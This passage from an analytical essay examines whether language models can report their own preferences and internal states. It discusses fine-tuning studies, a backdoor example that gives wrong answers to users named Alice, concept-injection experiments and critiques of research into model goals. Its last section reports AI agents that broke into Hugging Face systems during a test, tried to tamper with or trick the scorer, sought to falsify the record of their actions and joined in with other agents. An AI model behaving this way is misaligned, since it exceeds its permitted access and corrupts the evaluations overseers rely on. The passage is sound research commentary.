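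Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models could report something more precise. They invented choices for 100 characters, including a Macbeth who was shopping for a flat. Each character had to choose between two options that differed in five respects, and had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each. Suppose that Macbeth gives natural light a weight of 80 and high ceilings a weight of −40, and that the flats are otherwise alike. A flat that scores 0.9 for light and 0.8 for ceilings is worth

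80 × 0.9 − 40 × 0.8 = 40

to him. A flat that scores 0.5 and 0.1 is worth 36, so he takes the brighter one.

The researchers fine-tuned two OpenAI models on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. They used new choices to estimate the weights each model had learned. They also asked each model how heavily it was weighing each attribute, using separate conversations so that it couldn't infer the answer from those choices.

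| Correlation of reported weights with learned weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before it learned the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After it learned the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models' poor results show that common sense was not enough to guess the weights. A correlation of 0.54 is still modest, since the learned weights then account for only about 29 per cent of the variation in the reported ones. The further training on half the characters improved the reports about the other half. It also improved the reports about 100 new characters whose preferences the models had to generate themselves, raising the correlations from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. The best result that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is a correlation of about 0.80.

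It remains unclear whether the models were introspecting. A model that learned to choose as Macbeth would may also have learned to say what Macbeth values, without examining its own states. The models were also answering on behalf of characters, so their reports show how they would choose in a role, not what they want for themselves, if they want anything.

A similar doubt applies to a 2024 study by Felix Binder and colleagues, in which models learned to predict their own answers better than other models could predict them. Lindsey cites the objection that models are good at predicting any model similar to them, and each model is most similar to itself.

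If we only want to predict what a model will do, an accurate report is useful whether or not it comes from introspection. But Plunkett and colleagues could check the reports only because they could measure the weights from the models' choices. It is risky to assume that reports we can't check are equally accurate.

### Fine-tuning and hypnosis

A disposition that a model acquires in fine-tuning looks rather like a post-hypnotic suggestion. Someone else chose the behaviour, a cue may trigger it, and the model may be unable to report where it came from. Smith and colleagues give the example of a model that learned in fine-tuning to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice.

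They compare such a model with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to make its owner believe something, or it may only have learned that whining gets it outside. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, the simpler explanation is more likely. If the model still gives Alice a wrong answer when she has just stated the right one, it probably isn't trying to mislead her. This test, like Orne and colleagues' waiting-room experiment, works by changing the circumstances instead of asking for a reason.

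The comparison with hypnosis fails in other respects. A hypnotist gives an instruction in words that the subject understands and may be able to resist. Fine-tuning changes a network's weights until its outputs match the examples, so the model has no instruction to consider. A hypnotised person also has goals of her own, and we can ask whether the suggestion conflicts with them. All of a model's dispositions come from training of some kind, so it is hard to say which of them are its own.

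The explanations also differ, because Moll's subject gave a dubious reason for a single act, while Betley's models correctly described a general tendency. A hypnotised person like Betley's models would say, "I touch my forehead whenever I hear that word", without knowing that anyone had told her to. The student who kept smoothing his hair could have said something similar, but only because he had noticed himself doing it, whereas Betley's models described their tendency with no record of their choices in the prompt.

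### Planting a thought

A model's report about its internal state is hard to check without knowing what the state is. Lindsey solved this problem by creating the state himself. He recorded a model's activations when he asked it to talk about each of 50 words. From the activations for each word, he subtracted the model's average activations for other words, which left a pattern that represented the concept. He then told the model that he might inject a thought into its activations, added one of these patterns as it responded, and asked whether it noticed anything.

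To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before mentioning the injected concept, and then identify the concept correctly. A model that only says "bread" hasn't shown that it detected the thought before saying the word. With the best settings, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. The injections didn't make the model more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards yes doesn't explain its reports.

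In another experiment, Lindsey showed the model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but filled in its answer himself with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say that word, it usually said the answer was an accident. If he injected the concept of bread into the activations for the sentence, before the word appeared, the model was more likely to say it had meant to. Injecting the concept after the word appeared had no similar effect.

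So the model's answer depended partly on what it had represented before the word appeared, but it was false, because Lindsey had chosen the word. The model also invented an explanation of why bread had come to mind, and in one example it went on to question that explanation as odd. A model's claim that it intended something can therefore depend on an earlier internal state even when the reason it gives is a confabulation.

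Other researchers have found similar abilities in models from other companies. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) lists several such studies, including one in which Rivera and Africa fine-tuned models to detect up to 95.5 per cent of injections and identify 71.2 per cent of unfamiliar concepts, with no false alarms. According to *Latent Introspection* (2026), openly available models write by default that nothing has happened, but the probabilities they assign to possible answers show that the injection has registered.

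A simpler explanation is that the models detect only that something is unusual. *Latent Introspection* cites evidence that models that can detect injections can't reliably distinguish them from comparable changes to their input text. Identifying the injected concept requires more than that, but it is still far from reporting a goal, because someone can know that she is thinking about bread without knowing whether she wants any.

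### Beliefs, goals and roles

We can often infer a creature's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. Smith and colleagues point out that we are fairly sure what animals want, which is mostly to feed, flee, fight and mate, so we can infer something about their beliefs from their actions. We don't know what a chatbot wants or believes. In an ordinary conversation its only actions are words, and we are often trying to find out whether those words are sincere.

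One honesty test casts a model as a secret service agent guarding documents beneath the White House. The prompt implies a security breach, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but it also described itself snapping to attention and holding his gaze, so it was probably writing fiction rather than trying to deceive anyone. Smith and colleagues instead told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, and found it very hard to convince it otherwise. They conclude that the prompt had changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its false answers about its identity were sincere.

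Summerfield and colleagues compare language models to actors. An actor may improvise the part of a gangster convincingly, but this doesn't show that he would hurt a rival offstage. They think researchers studying whether AI systems secretly pursue their own goals are repeating the mistakes of those who tried to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. The ape researchers collected impressive anecdotes until the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every session with a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting him.

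Researchers can prompt a language model in much the same way. They may tell it both to finish its work at all costs and to shut itself down, then conclude that it is resisting shutdown if it sometimes keeps working. Summerfield and colleagues suggest trying the same conflict with a harmless subject. A model told both to recommend one dessert and that another is better might be just as inconsistent, and nobody would find this alarming.

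Neither paper denies that models could have goals, and both recommend comparisons that could distinguish a goal from obedience, reflex or role-play. Smith and colleagues add that systems that act through software tools may be easier to interpret, because their actions can contradict their statements.

### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test. Soon afterwards, The Decoder reported, citing OpenAI, that they had done it to steal solutions to the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded instead that the agents seem to have mainly wanted to understand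 how the test's automatic scorer worked.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' original chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had posted on a message board. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, says that the reason agents gave most often for joining the attack was to learn about the scorer so they could trick or tamper with it. Other stated reasons were to get solutions to particular tasks, credentials or shared infrastructure.

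The agents' circumstances also support METR's conclusion. To pass, an agent had to submit a "flag", a piece of data meant to prove it had broken into a target program. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents worked out how to generate flags without breaking in. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in an unintended way. Many were also confident that their own tasks had no legitimate solution. An agent in this position has more use for information about the scorer than for an answer key.

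The agents attacked Hugging Face even though they could already produce the flags, so by Ward and colleagues' test of intention, they can't have attacked it only to get flags.

The hint study is a reason to be cautious about trusting the chains of thought, but it covered only single answers, while these agents planned complicated projects in writing. Smith and colleagues argued in 2025 that models at the time struggled to carry out complex deception without writing out their plans. The agents looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions, but METR found no sign that they wanted to falsify their reasoning. One explanation METR offers is that OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their chains of thought.

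An agent's reasoning could more easily leave out the influence of other agents. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. Some may have joined because others had and then cited the scorer, just as models in the hint study gave an argument without mentioning the hint. METR's explanation does include a general inclination to help their "peers". Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. That would be odd if each agent's only goal were to pass, although recruiters looked for agents with little left to lose.

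METR's conclusion is plausible, but it is an interpretation of records, not the result of an experiment. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI systems that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report, though METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. The investigators also had no access to the model behind most of the activity, so they couldn't tell it how the scorer really worked and see whether it still targeted Hugging Face.

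Some of Summerfield and colleagues' criticisms don't apply here. METR used a large body of records, considered a rival motive, and did not study a fictional scenario written to provoke an attack. But the test did ask the agents to break into software, and it unintentionally gave many of them impossible tasks, so it is hard to tell how much of their behaviour came from lasting goals and how much from the situation.

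We also have better evidence of these agents' beliefs than we usually do in a conversation. If they had thought only the flag mattered, they could have submitted it and stopped. Their belief about the scorer and their attempts to deceive it suggest that they wanted to pass, or to help other agents pass.

But learning about the scorer was only a means to passing, and the records don't show why passing mattered to the agents. They may have valued the score itself or been trying to finish their assigned task. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, though The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations of such incidents to do so. An experimenter could tell similar agents that the score no longer counted and see whether they carried on, but OpenAI told METR that even OpenAI's own researchers could not use the main model involved.
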